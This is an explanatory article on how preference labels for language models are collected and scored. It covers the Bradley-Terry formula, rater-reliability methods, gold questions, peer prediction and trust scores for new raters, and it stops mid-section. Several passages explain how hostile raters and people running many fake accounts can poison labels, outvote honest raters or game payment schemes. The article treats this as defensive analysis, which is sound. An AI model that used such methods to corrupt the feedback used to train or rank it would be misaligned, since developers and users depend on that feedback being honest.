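# Rater reliability and resistance to fake accounts in preference data collection

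## What is preference data, and how can raters spoil it?

Preference data is a record of judgements about which of two or more outputs is better. AI developers collect it mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a good poem, has no correct answer that a program can check. Developers instead ask raters, who are people or, increasingly, other models, to judge which output is better. They then use these judgements to train new models and to rank existing ones. Both uses assume that the rater looked at the outputs and chose honestly. Often they also assume that each account belongs to a different rater.

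### From a click to a score

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o received the same prompt, which asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser and plays on the idea that goldfish remember only three seconds. There is no correct answer, and Lambert doesn't pick a winner. If a rater picks A, then the prompt, the two poems and the label "A" make up one preference pair.

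Suppose also that the rater did this on Arena, a public website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. LMArena (2025) published a dataset of 140,000 conversations in which each vote is a row containing the two models, the conversation and either a winner, "tie" or "both bad". None of the fields it lists gives the rater's reason, so the row doesn't show whether the rater read the answers carefully or voted at random.

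A developer can use that row to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which output raters would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. If poem A scores 1.5 and poem B scores 0.5, then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73.

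In training, the developer works backwards from the choices to the scores that make them most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Each label pushes the gap between two scores up or down, and the push is stronger the more the label contradicts the current scores. In the goldfish example, a label for A pushes with a strength of 0.27 and a label for B with 0.73. A false label on a fairly clear pair therefore pushes almost three times as hard as a true one.

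The finished reward model can then grade far more answers than any group of people could read, and a developer trains a chatbot to earn high grades from it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its effect can be large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected about 40,000 preference pairs for the chipmaker NVIDIA and trained reward models on them. Using one of these to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The same training can teach a chatbot whatever the raters favored, good or bad.

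The same vote can also help to rank models. Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score for each model rather than each answer, and sorts the models by score. The formula determines only the gaps between scores, so LMArena set one older model, Mixtral-8x7b, at 1114 and measured the rest from there. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The two uses overlap because the company also shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Arena also sells testing to companies, and Lambert reports that this service reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months.

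The formula is a simplification even when every rater is honest. It reduces helpfulness, tone, length and taste to one number and assumes that number doesn't change. Lambert points out that people's preferences shift during labelling and depend on the question's framing. At high complexity they can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

### Who gets to rate, and what they get for it

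Developers collect labels in several settings, which differ a good deal in how easily a stranger can get in.

Task marketplaces take applications from the general public and offer small paid jobs. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, name Amazon Mechanical Turk, Scale AI, Figure Eight and Yandex Toloka. Raters are usually paid per finished task, so they earn more by working faster, even if they do it by skipping the reading.

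Managed annotation firms recruit and supervise raters on a client's behalf. This category overlaps with the marketplaces listed above, since Scale AI also managed many of NVIDIA's raters. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and a second firm, Translated. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair independently and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Scale AI set pay by project, skill and local cost of living. Translated paid at least the local minimum wage and restricted new sign-ups to prevent excessive competition for work, not as a security measure. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000, and much of the work in the first batches is thrown away.

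Open voting sites, by contrast, have few entry requirements. According to Arena's help page of April 2026, visitors can use parts of the site without logging in, and they need only a Google login or a non-temporary email address to create an account. Voters aren't paid, but they get free use of many models, and an account adds higher usage limits and a saved history. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites everyone to vote as often as they like, although researchers in 2024 listed a daily cap per IP address among its filters. Other sites are stricter. For example, TTS Arena, where visitors compare synthetic voices, requires an account at least 30 days old on the AI platform Hugging Face.

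Feedback buttons in products let ordinary users act as raters. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side, and the research institute Ai2 puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its demonstrations. Anyone who can open an account can press the buttons, and the most they gain is a better product later. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is weaker evidence than a preference pair because it judges one answer without comparing it to another, though developers have training methods that can use it.

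A model rater is a language model that produces preference labels in place of a person or alongside one. A developer chooses the model, writes its instructions and pays for the computing. The model has no account and receives no pay, so there is no financial incentive to rush, but any bias it has affects every label it produces. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 as a rater. Wang and colleagues criticise that choice because GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86% of the time on a standard test and tended to favour its own writing. Paid raters may also pass their work to a chatbot without saying so. Wang and colleagues banned their raters from using such tools, and both firms took measures to prevent it.

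### Unreliable raters, and honest ones who disagree

Raters produce bad labels for different reasons. A careless rater could judge the pair but doesn't read it properly. A mistaken rater reads it but judges it wrongly, often for lack of knowledge. A spammer clicks through as many tasks as possible for the pay. A hostile rater votes to bring about a particular outcome, such as a higher rank for one company's model.

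Shejole and colleagues put much of this into the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the two scores:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s_A − s_B)))

A fully reliable rater has β = 1 and picks poem A with probability 0.73, as before. A rater with β = 0 picks at random, whatever the scores. A rater with β = −1 tends to pick the poem with the lower score, and so picks A with probability 0.27.

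Hostile raters do more damage than random ones. In the goldfish example, if one vote in ten comes from someone flipping a coin, poem A's share of the votes falls from 73% to 71%, and a developer who fits the formula to those votes finds a gap of about 0.89 instead of 1. If the same tenth always goes to B, A's share falls to 66% and the gap to about 0.65. Hostile raters can also choose which gap to attack, whereas coin-flippers pull every gap towards zero.

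This scheme fits mistaken raters less well. A rater who knows no chemistry may still judge poems reliably, but a single β averages their reliability on the two subjects. Raters may also make the same errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rater who rewards a confident answer that is wrong. If most raters share that weakness, hiring more of them makes the wrong result look more certain.

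A rater may also choose poem B because they sincerely prefer it. That label is useful information, but in the data it looks exactly like a careless click. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sort doubtful votes on open sites into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones. "Arbitrary" is their word for sincere votes on questions of taste, which they don't regard as noise. They asked four motivated computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is tiny, but these were close to ideal raters, and a platform that removed people for disagreeing would have had little reason to keep them.

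Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a related scale, but some of that agreement comes from discarding labels that disagreed. They credit the figure partly to this filtering, which kept the three labels that agreed best on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Their raters were also specialists with detailed instructions, which surely helped.

There is little sign that bad raters form a separate group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each rater's judgements varied within a single theme, compared with random answering. Most raters did better than random, and the scores spread out continuously, with no gap between good and bad raters. Sorting raters by intention is also difficult, because a platform sees only the pattern of their answers and has to guess at the intention behind it. According to the review in *Balancing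 Quality and Variation* (2025), some researchers define spammers by their intention to finish fast and the repeated patterns this leaves, while others have found that genuine raters fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

### One person, many accounts

Most platforms respond to unreliable raters by keeping some kind of trust score, a running estimate of how reliable an account's judgements are. The platform wants to know how reliable the person is, but the score is tied to the account, which is an old problem in computer security.

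*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the problem of fake accounts its usual name. Douceur was writing about computer networks that protect themselves through redundancy, for instance by storing a file with several strangers in case one of them is dishonest. Redundancy fails if the strangers are all the same party. In a Sybil attack, a single party forges multiple identities. A Sybil account is one of several accounts that a single person or program runs while posing as different raters.

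Douceur considers a network with no central authority to certify identities. A newcomer can then prove that two names belong to two parties only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with fifty times that participant's computing power can support fifty names. The network also has to test all the names at the same time. Otherwise, a single party can pass the test, free up its computer, and pass again under a new name, as often as it likes.

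The scheme still fails if accepted members can vouch for newcomers. If five members are enough to admit someone, an attacker who gets five false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker can exploit poor coordination among honest members. If 100 of them run their tests at different times, the attacker can show a different name to each group of five and get 20 names accepted.

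To keep false names out, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to test all the names at the same moment. They could also accept a name only if more participants vouch for it than there are dishonest parties in the system. Douceur concludes that no large network can meet these conditions.

Unlike Douceur's network, a rating platform has a central operator that can refuse accounts. But a central authority solves the problem only if it gives each party exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing so. An open voting site that accepts any working email address relies on email providers to tell people apart, and one person can hold several addresses. A qualification test has the same weakness as the puzzles, since someone who passes it once can pass it again under another name.

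Raters use extra accounts for two purposes. One is re-entry, which means returning under a new account after losing trust or being removed under an old one. Re-entry requires only one active account at a time. It works because evidence against the old account, however strong, doesn't carry over to the new one. A rater has a reason to start over whenever a new account is worth more than the damaged one.

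The other purpose is to run many accounts at once, which defeats checks that compare raters with each other. Suppose a platform collects five labels for each pair and keeps the three that agree best. Someone who controls three of the five accounts decides the result, and the two honest raters look like outliers. If the platform also scores raters by how often they agree with others, the fake accounts raise each other's scores and lower those of the honest raters. A ban on returning raters would not prevent this, because the person running the accounts may have no bad record.

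Account cost is the money, time or documents needed to obtain one more usable account, and it also affects re-entry and outvoting differently. A rater who re-enters needs one new account per removal and can use it for all the work done before the next removal. A person who wants to outvote others on the same pair needs several accounts before the first false label counts.

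## How can raters be scored when there is no answer key?

A trust score needs evidence about each rater, but most preference pairs have no known correct answer. Platforms therefore include a few pairs whose answers they know, show a rater the same pair twice, or compare raters with one another. Comparing raters can score people whose work nobody has checked, but it relies on stronger assumptions about the raters as a group.

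### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose answer the platform already has, placed unmarked among ordinary tasks. A rater's score is the share of gold questions they answer correctly.

Good gold questions are hard to find in preference data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements. The answer must be close to certain, because a platform cannot judge a rater's effort from which of two goldfish poems they prefer. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will take care only on the questions they recognize as checks.

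Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find pairs with a clear enough answer to serve as gold questions. The pairs with predictions furthest from 50% become candidates, which human experts can then filter. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions. The drawback is that all the gold questions are easy, so a rater who reads carefully only when the choice is obvious will still pass.

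They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants for online studies. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to choose, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

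Among people who saw the ordinary-looking gold questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1%. Among people who saw gold questions with the added line, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated good raters from bad ones better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but that difference is suggestive at best because each half had only 45 people, with seven scored answers per person.

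Two gold questions are also too few to judge an individual, since someone who flips a coin gets both right one time in four. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten would stop almost every coin-flipper, but a rater who is right 92% of the time would pass only 43% of the time, so the platform has to allow some mistakes. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, and warn that a small set leaves the system open to attack.

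### Expert checks and repeated pairs

A platform can ask an expert to judge a sample of pairs that the rater has already labelled, instead of planting questions. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a paper from an overlapping team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this sample must be. They assume that a rater judges a share c of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest.

Two careful people often disagree, so it takes many checks against an expert to tell a careful rater from a random one. Suppose every pair is like the goldfish poems, where 73% of people prefer A. A careful rater and a careful expert then agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 240 checked pairs.

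Real datasets give similar results. For three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a reasonably reliable verdict took between 100 and 500 checked pairs, even in the best case, where the checker knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. The fourth dataset had mostly clear-cut pairs and needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them every week. The researchers point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling.

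Their alternative is to show raters some of their own pairs again and count how often the two labels match:

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats their choice 95% of the time, and a rater who picks at random does so 50% of the time. With eight repeated pairs and a pass mark of seven, about 6% of careful raters fail and about 4% of random raters pass. The platform needs no expert, and raters with unusual tastes are not penalized because each rater is compared only with themselves.

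This efficiency depends on careless raters choosing at random, because repeated pairs measure how consistent a rater is, which is not quite the same as how good they are. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one. A hostile rater who always picks the worse answer is also perfectly consistent. Someone who always clicks on the left passes too, unless the platform swaps the answers' positions when it repeats the pair.

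### Estimating the answers and the raters together

The simplest way to compare raters is to take a majority vote on each pair and score each rater by how often they were in the majority. This gives every vote equal weight, so two mediocre raters can outvote an excellent one. It also doesn't use all the information in the pattern of agreement between raters.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs, and assume for now that each pair has a right answer. All three agree on 60 pairs. The other two outvote Cal on 25 pairs, Ben on 10 and Ana on 5. If the majority's label counts as correct, Ana scores 95%, Ben 90% and Cal 75%.

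Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for improving on those figures. They were working on patient records, which contain errors even though nobody may know the patient's true answer. Their algorithm is a loop:

1. Guess the answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by marking their labels against the guesses.
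3. Reweight the votes so that more accurate raters count for more, and guess the answers again, this time as probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation-maximization, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

The weights in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. If a rater is right with probability p, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, their vote for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). For several independent raters the odds multiply, which is the same as adding logarithms, so each vote gets this weight:

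weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. A 60% rater has a weight of only 0.41, and five of them together have 2.03. One 90% rater therefore narrowly outweighs five 60% raters who all disagree with them, and in that case has a 54% chance of being right. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A 20% rater has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A is evidence for B.

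In the example, the first reweighting gives Ana a weight of 2.94, Ben 2.20 and Cal 1.10. On the five pairs where Ben and Cal outvoted Ana, they are still more likely to be right, but with a probability of only 59%. Ana's estimated accuracy therefore rises a little, and so does her weight. By the fourth guess, Ana is more likely to be right on those five pairs. Without anyone checking an answer, the loop eventually settles on accuracies of 98% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 71% for Cal, and a 79% chance that Ana was right on the five pairs.

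The full algorithm keeps a table of error rates for each rater instead of one accuracy figure. Toloka's documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* calls this table an error matrix. It records how often the rater gives each response for each true answer, so it can capture habits such as favoring the left answer. Suppose a rater says "left" 95% of the time when the left answer is better, but also 40% of the time when the right answer is better. Their vote for the left answer has a weight of ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87. Their vote for the right answer has a weight of ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, because they rarely say "right" when the left answer is better.

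However, accuracies of 2%, 14% and 29%, with every answer reversed, would fit the 100 pairs exactly as well, and nothing in the labels shows which version is true. Starting from a majority vote leads to the true version only if most raters are better than chance.

### CrowdBT, a version for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's algorithm assumes that each item has one true answer, which doesn't suit a pair of poems that divides readers 73 to 27. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the idea with the Bradley-Terry formula and called the result Crowd-BT, now often written CrowdBT. In their model, rater k reports the Bradley-Terry winner with probability η_k and the loser otherwise:

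P(rater k picks A) = η_k × P(A beats B) + (1 − η_k) × P(B beats A)

For the goldfish poems, a rater with η_k = 0.9 picks poem A with probability 0.68. At η_k = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 regardless of the poems' scores, so a spammer's labels don't affect the scores. At η_k = 0.1, it is 0.32. Labels from a rater with η_k = 0 have the same effect as the opposite labels from a perfect rater, so the method can use labels from someone who is hostile or has misread the instructions.

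Chen and colleagues fit the model by repeatedly alternating between two steps. They hold the raters' numbers, η_k, fixed and find the best scores for the items, then hold the scores fixed and find the best numbers for the raters. This can get stuck on a poor solution, so the starting point matters. They recommend starting with η_k = 1 for everyone, reasoning that most raters are good. If bad raters might dominate, they suggest estimating the starting values from a few gold questions.

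The same model can help decide which rater should label which pair. Pairs with a confident answer are useful for testing raters, while good raters' labels are most valuable on uncertain pairs. In experiments on real data, choosing pairs and raters this way reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost.

Shejole and colleagues instead model raters with the reliability number β, which multiplies the gap between two scores. The two models differ on easy pairs. A CrowdBT rater with η_k = 0.9 gets about one pair in ten wrong however obvious the choice, as if by misclicking. A rater with a low but positive β struggles with close pairs but rarely fails on obvious ones, which is closer to skimming. Both fitted models give little weight to people who answer almost at random, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains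 for the version with β.

Neither model handles habits well, such as a rater's tendency to choose the left-hand answer. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that CrowdBT cannot detect this kind of bias and gives the rater an η_k near 0.5, as if they were guessing. CrowdBT therefore discards any useful judgements the rater may still make.

CrowdBT also estimates a separate score for each item on a fixed list. This suits a leaderboard, where the same models are compared repeatedly. But each chatbot answer usually appears in only one pair, often with one label, so there is little overlap for comparing raters. A method for that kind of data has to connect raters in some other way.

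### Scoring users through unequal models

Ordinary users are the hardest raters to test. When ChatGPT shows someone two answers, that person wrote the prompt, so the platform can't slip in a gold question or ask for the same judgement twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from deliberately unequal models. If the stronger model wins a share μ of comparisons among careful people, then

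P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + c(μ − 1/2)

where c is again the share of pairs the user judges carefully. With μ = 0.74, a fully careful user picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average, a half-careful one in 31 and a random clicker in 25. Luck typically moves these counts by three or four, so 50 comparisons separate the extremes but not users who differ only a little.

An EM loop estimates how care varies across all users and then gives each user a score. But it can't determine μ from the clicks alone. If everyone is always careful and μ is 0.6, the data look the same as if μ were 1 and everyone were careful a fifth of the time. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ by labelling a few tens of pairs. That may be optimistic, since with 30 labels the standard error on a 74% win rate would be about eight points.

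The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who each judged 50 pairs. Careful choices came from a reward model, and the rest were coin flips. The researchers then removed the 20% of users estimated to be least careful and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the remaining labels. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one.

| Win rate of stronger model (μ) | All users | After filtering | If the true care levels were known |
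|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last row serves as a control. The two models are equal, so the method has no quality gap to use and filtering brings no gain. A very large gap is also a problem, according to Cai and Li, because the losing answers become too weak to be good training material.

The main limitation is that no real users took part. Cai and Li also acknowledge assuming that a user takes the same care on every prompt and that all users have the same mix of prompts. A programmer who asks mostly about code, where the "weaker" model might be the better one, would look careless. The value of c runs only from 0 to 1, so the method cannot represent hostile users, and someone who recognises the stronger model's style and picks its answers without reading them would look careful. A leaderboard could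 not use the method to screen votes, because it requires knowing in advance which model is better.

### Trust, ignore or invert

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared reward model to compare raters even if they never label the same pair. Its method, TriTrust, gives each rater a trust number that multiplies the gap between the reward model's scores for the two items in a pair, as β does. Raters don't need to label the same pairs because the reward model can score items it has never seen.

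TriTrust adjusts the reward model and a trust number for each rater at the same time. When a rater's labels match the reward model's current scores, their trust goes up and their labels have more influence on the next update. When the labels are unrelated to the scores, trust moves towards zero. When they consistently contradict the scores, trust becomes negative and the labels count in reverse.

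The mirror-image problem from the Ana, Ben and Cal example also appears here. If every score and every trust number changes sign, the predictions stay the same, but a robot trained on those scores would pursue the opposite of its goal. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with all scores equal and all raters equally trusted, so the first update works much like a vote. They compared this neutral start with a large random one, running each 200 times for three groups of simulated raters. The table shows how often the method found the right version.

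| Raters | Neutral start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten raters. With the neutral start, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, roughly half the time when the numbers were equal, and almost never when hostile raters were in the majority. Random raters made little difference to this boundary.

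Inversion improved performance in tests on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of the four simulated raters was hostile. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward and close to 0% for a standard method that weighted all raters equally. On a walking task, a version using CrowdBT's formula learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850 points, while TriTrust reached about 950.

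A consistently hostile rater can even be more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters, three random raters and 500 comparisons, the walking robot scored 263. When a hostile rater replaced one of the random ones, the robot scored 533, though each setup was run only five times.

These hostile raters were easy to handle because they always opposed the right answer. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who did so only some of the time, its trust score settled near zero or slightly above, so the method mostly ignored it. A person who votes honestly except when one company's model appears would probably earn high trust, because the score averages over all their votes. Hosseini and colleagues list the use of a single score per rater as a limitation, along with the need for a reliable majority. Their proof also requires raters to judge some of the same pairs, but raters in the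 robot tests did not. They also warn that inverting a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view.

### Paying raters by their scores

The scores described so far only determine how much weight each label gets. A platform can also base raters' pay on them, which gives raters a reason to care about their scores and to game them.

Raters are usually paid a base amount plus a bonus for passing a test, as in the Prolific experiment. The alternative is to make pay rise in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the two in a model where the company announces the terms and the rater then decides how careful to be. Raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to offer more money if the test is unreliable and careful raters sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck.

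The company does worse than it would if it could see raters' effort directly. With n checked pairs, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3 under a bonus and by 4 under proportional pay. The loss shrinks more slowly under a bonus because, once the test is precise, raters can ease off until they are just safely above the pass mark.

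The quality of each check also matters. If a rater is careful on 80% of pairs like the goldfish poems, the formulas imply that expert checks would need about 36 times as many pairs as repeats with δ = 0.1 to reduce the loss under proportional pay to the same level. This again assumes that careless raters choose at random, but once pay depends on consistency, a rater has an incentive to follow a simple rule such as "pick the longer answer" instead.

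Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark keeps the rater's effort close to a chosen level, which proportional pay does not guarantee. Neither paper shows that bonuses make real raters more careful. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn one, so there was no group without a bonus for comparison.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 as a way to pay raters for honesty without gold questions. The platform uses one rater's label to forecast another rater's label for the same item, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. If the other raters are honest, a rater's true opinion produces the best forecast, so honesty earns the most. But the platform has to know in advance how raters' opinions are correlated. Dishonest answers can also be stable, because if everyone else always says "left", a rater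 earns the most by saying "left" too.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. They pay raters for agreeing with a peer on the same item, minus the agreement that the two people's general habits would produce:

payment = agreement on the same pair − agreement expected by chance

Raters can be scored by how much more often they agree than their answering habits would predict. Two raters who always say "left" score zero because their habits predict that they will agree every time. If left and right are better equally often, two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, against 50% by chance, and score 0.18 per pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that raters do better than chance when they try and don't coordinate their answers pair by pair. Under those assumptions, honest effort by everyone is the best-paid stable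 outcome.

### When the raters are the same person

One person with two accounts can coordinate this way by entering the same random sequence of lefts and rights in both, without reading any of the responses. The accounts then agree on every pair, although the agreement expected from how often each picks left or right is only 50%. Each account earns 0.50 per pair, nearly three times the honest rate.

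Matching peers at random reduces the profit. If one person controls a share f of the accounts, each is matched with another of that person's accounts about f of the time. It earns 0.50f on average, because a random sequence earns nothing against honest peers. Honest raters earn 0.18(1 − f), so the fake accounts earn more than honest raters only when they make up more than about 26% of the total. But the same person could judge each pair properly once and enter that label from every account. Each account would then earn at least as much as an honest rater with the same accuracy, and the platform would pay many times for one judgement.

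The statistical methods can have the same problem. Suppose one person runs both Ben's and Cal's accounts and always gives the same label from each, while Ana agrees with them on 60 of 100 pairs. The majority vote always matches Ben and Cal, so Dawid and Skene's loop estimates their accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 60%, and stops at those estimates whatever the right answers were.

This happens because all these comparisons between raters assume that people make errors independently. Adding up log-odds weights is correct only if each vote is separate evidence, and a copied vote is not. Honest raters can also break the assumption, for example if they share a misconception or consult the same chatbot.

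The methods also assume that most raters are honest. Otherwise, they may get the scores backwards and trust the hostile raters instead. In the tests with ten raters, TriTrust failed once hostile raters outnumbered reliable ones. It would fail in the same way if one person controlled all the hostile accounts, because the methods score accounts rather than people.

Gold questions are less vulnerable to copying, because a wrong answer is still marked wrong when several accounts give it. They can also show which of two mirror-image solutions is correct. But, like a qualification test, they don't show whether two accounts belong to the same person.

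## How much should a new rater be trusted, and when should one be removed?

A trust score affects raters only through the platform's decisions. The platform must decide whether to admit a new rater, how much to trust them at first, and how long to keep them on probation. During probation, a rater gets less work, pay or influence than others, or is checked more often. Once a rater has full standing, the platform may still suspend or remove them, and may later let them return. For now, we assume that each person has exactly one account, which makes these decisions easier to follow.

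### The starting score

A newcomer hasn't answered any gold questions, so the platform has to choose a starting score. One common method, a Beta prior, credits the newcomer with a few imaginary answers and then adds the real ones:

trust score = (a + right answers) / (a + b + all answers)

Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers. The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible accuracy is for the rater, and the trust score is the distribution's average.

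A rater who starts at Beta(8,2) has a score of 0.80 before doing any work. A rater who starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a score of 0.50. If both then get five gold questions right and five wrong, the first rater's score falls to 13/20, or 0.65, and the second's stays at 6/12, or 0.50. The effect of the starting assumption fades as evidence builds up. After 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the scores are 0.53 and 0.50.

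Suppose a rater needs a score of 0.80 for full standing and goes on probation below 0.60. The table shows how long the average score takes to reach those levels from three starting points.

| Start | First score | A 90% rater reaches 0.80 after | A coin-flipper falls to 0.60 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8,2) | 0.80 | no gold questions | 20 gold questions |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 6 gold questions | already below |
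| Beta(2,8) | 0.20 | 60 gold questions | already below |

If one task in ten is a gold question, the generous start lets a rater who guesses at random label about 200 tasks before probation begins, and the strictest start keeps a good rater out of full standing for about 600. Beta(1,1) looks like a good compromise here, mainly because it counts as only two imaginary answers, which real ones soon outweigh. But this also makes early scores unstable, since one wrong answer lowers a newcomer's from 0.50 to 0.33.

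A score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. From a Beta(1,1) start, a rater has a score of 0.50 both on arrival and after five right and five wrong answers, though by then it is clear that they aren't right 90% of the time. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, deal with this in Cairn, a platform where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn starts everything at Beta(1,1) and reports a confidence figure next to each score:

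confidence = n / (n + 3)

where n is the amount of evidence so far. The newcomer would have a confidence of 0 and the rater with ten answers 0.77. Cairn also pulls thinly supported scores towards 0.5, so one rating of zero takes a new entry only from 0.5 to 0.458.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, long one of the best-known task marketplaces, gave newcomers the highest possible score. It rated workers mainly by approval rate, the share of their submissions that requesters (the customers who posted tasks) had accepted. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *QualificationRequirement*, every worker with fewer than 100 submissions had an approval rate of 100%. Amazon did this because one early rejection would otherwise move the rate by many points. This made a newcomer look the same as someone with thousands of approved tasks and no rejections. A worker with 60 approvals and 39 rejections also showed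 100%, and would drop to about 60% on their next submission.

The marketplace closed for good on September 30, 2026, as Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) explain, so these rules are now history.

### What a strict start costs honest newcomers

Requesters could exclude newcomers by requiring a minimum number of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that 5,000 was a common minimum. It estimated from a handful of Reddit posts that reaching this number took about 2.25 months at 20 hours a week, or nearly 200 hours.

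Most of that work paid badly. The median wage across the site was $2.54 an hour, compared with $4.14 for tasks that required a minimum number of approvals. At those rates, 200 hours of qualifying work would cost any newcomer, good or bad, roughly $320 in lost pay.

The experience requirement improved quality somewhat. The study gave two language tasks to workers with different records, in groups of about 15. In one task, workers marked every mention of two people or things in a document. Fewer than a quarter of the workers with approval rates below 99% did it well. Among those at 99% or above, workers with more approved tasks did better. In the other task, workers judged how positive or negative short texts were, and the groups with middling experience did worst. The study concludes that a minimum of 2,500 approved tasks would work about as well as 5,000. Groups of 15 are too small to settle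 the exact number, but the results give little support for a universal threshold of 5,000.

The study favors a short trial task that almost anyone can do, followed by an invitation to those who do it well. The trial measures the skill the requester needs and takes minutes instead of months.

### Stopping the test at the right moment

A trial needs a rule for when to stop. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test, which checks the evidence after every answer and ends the trial once the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

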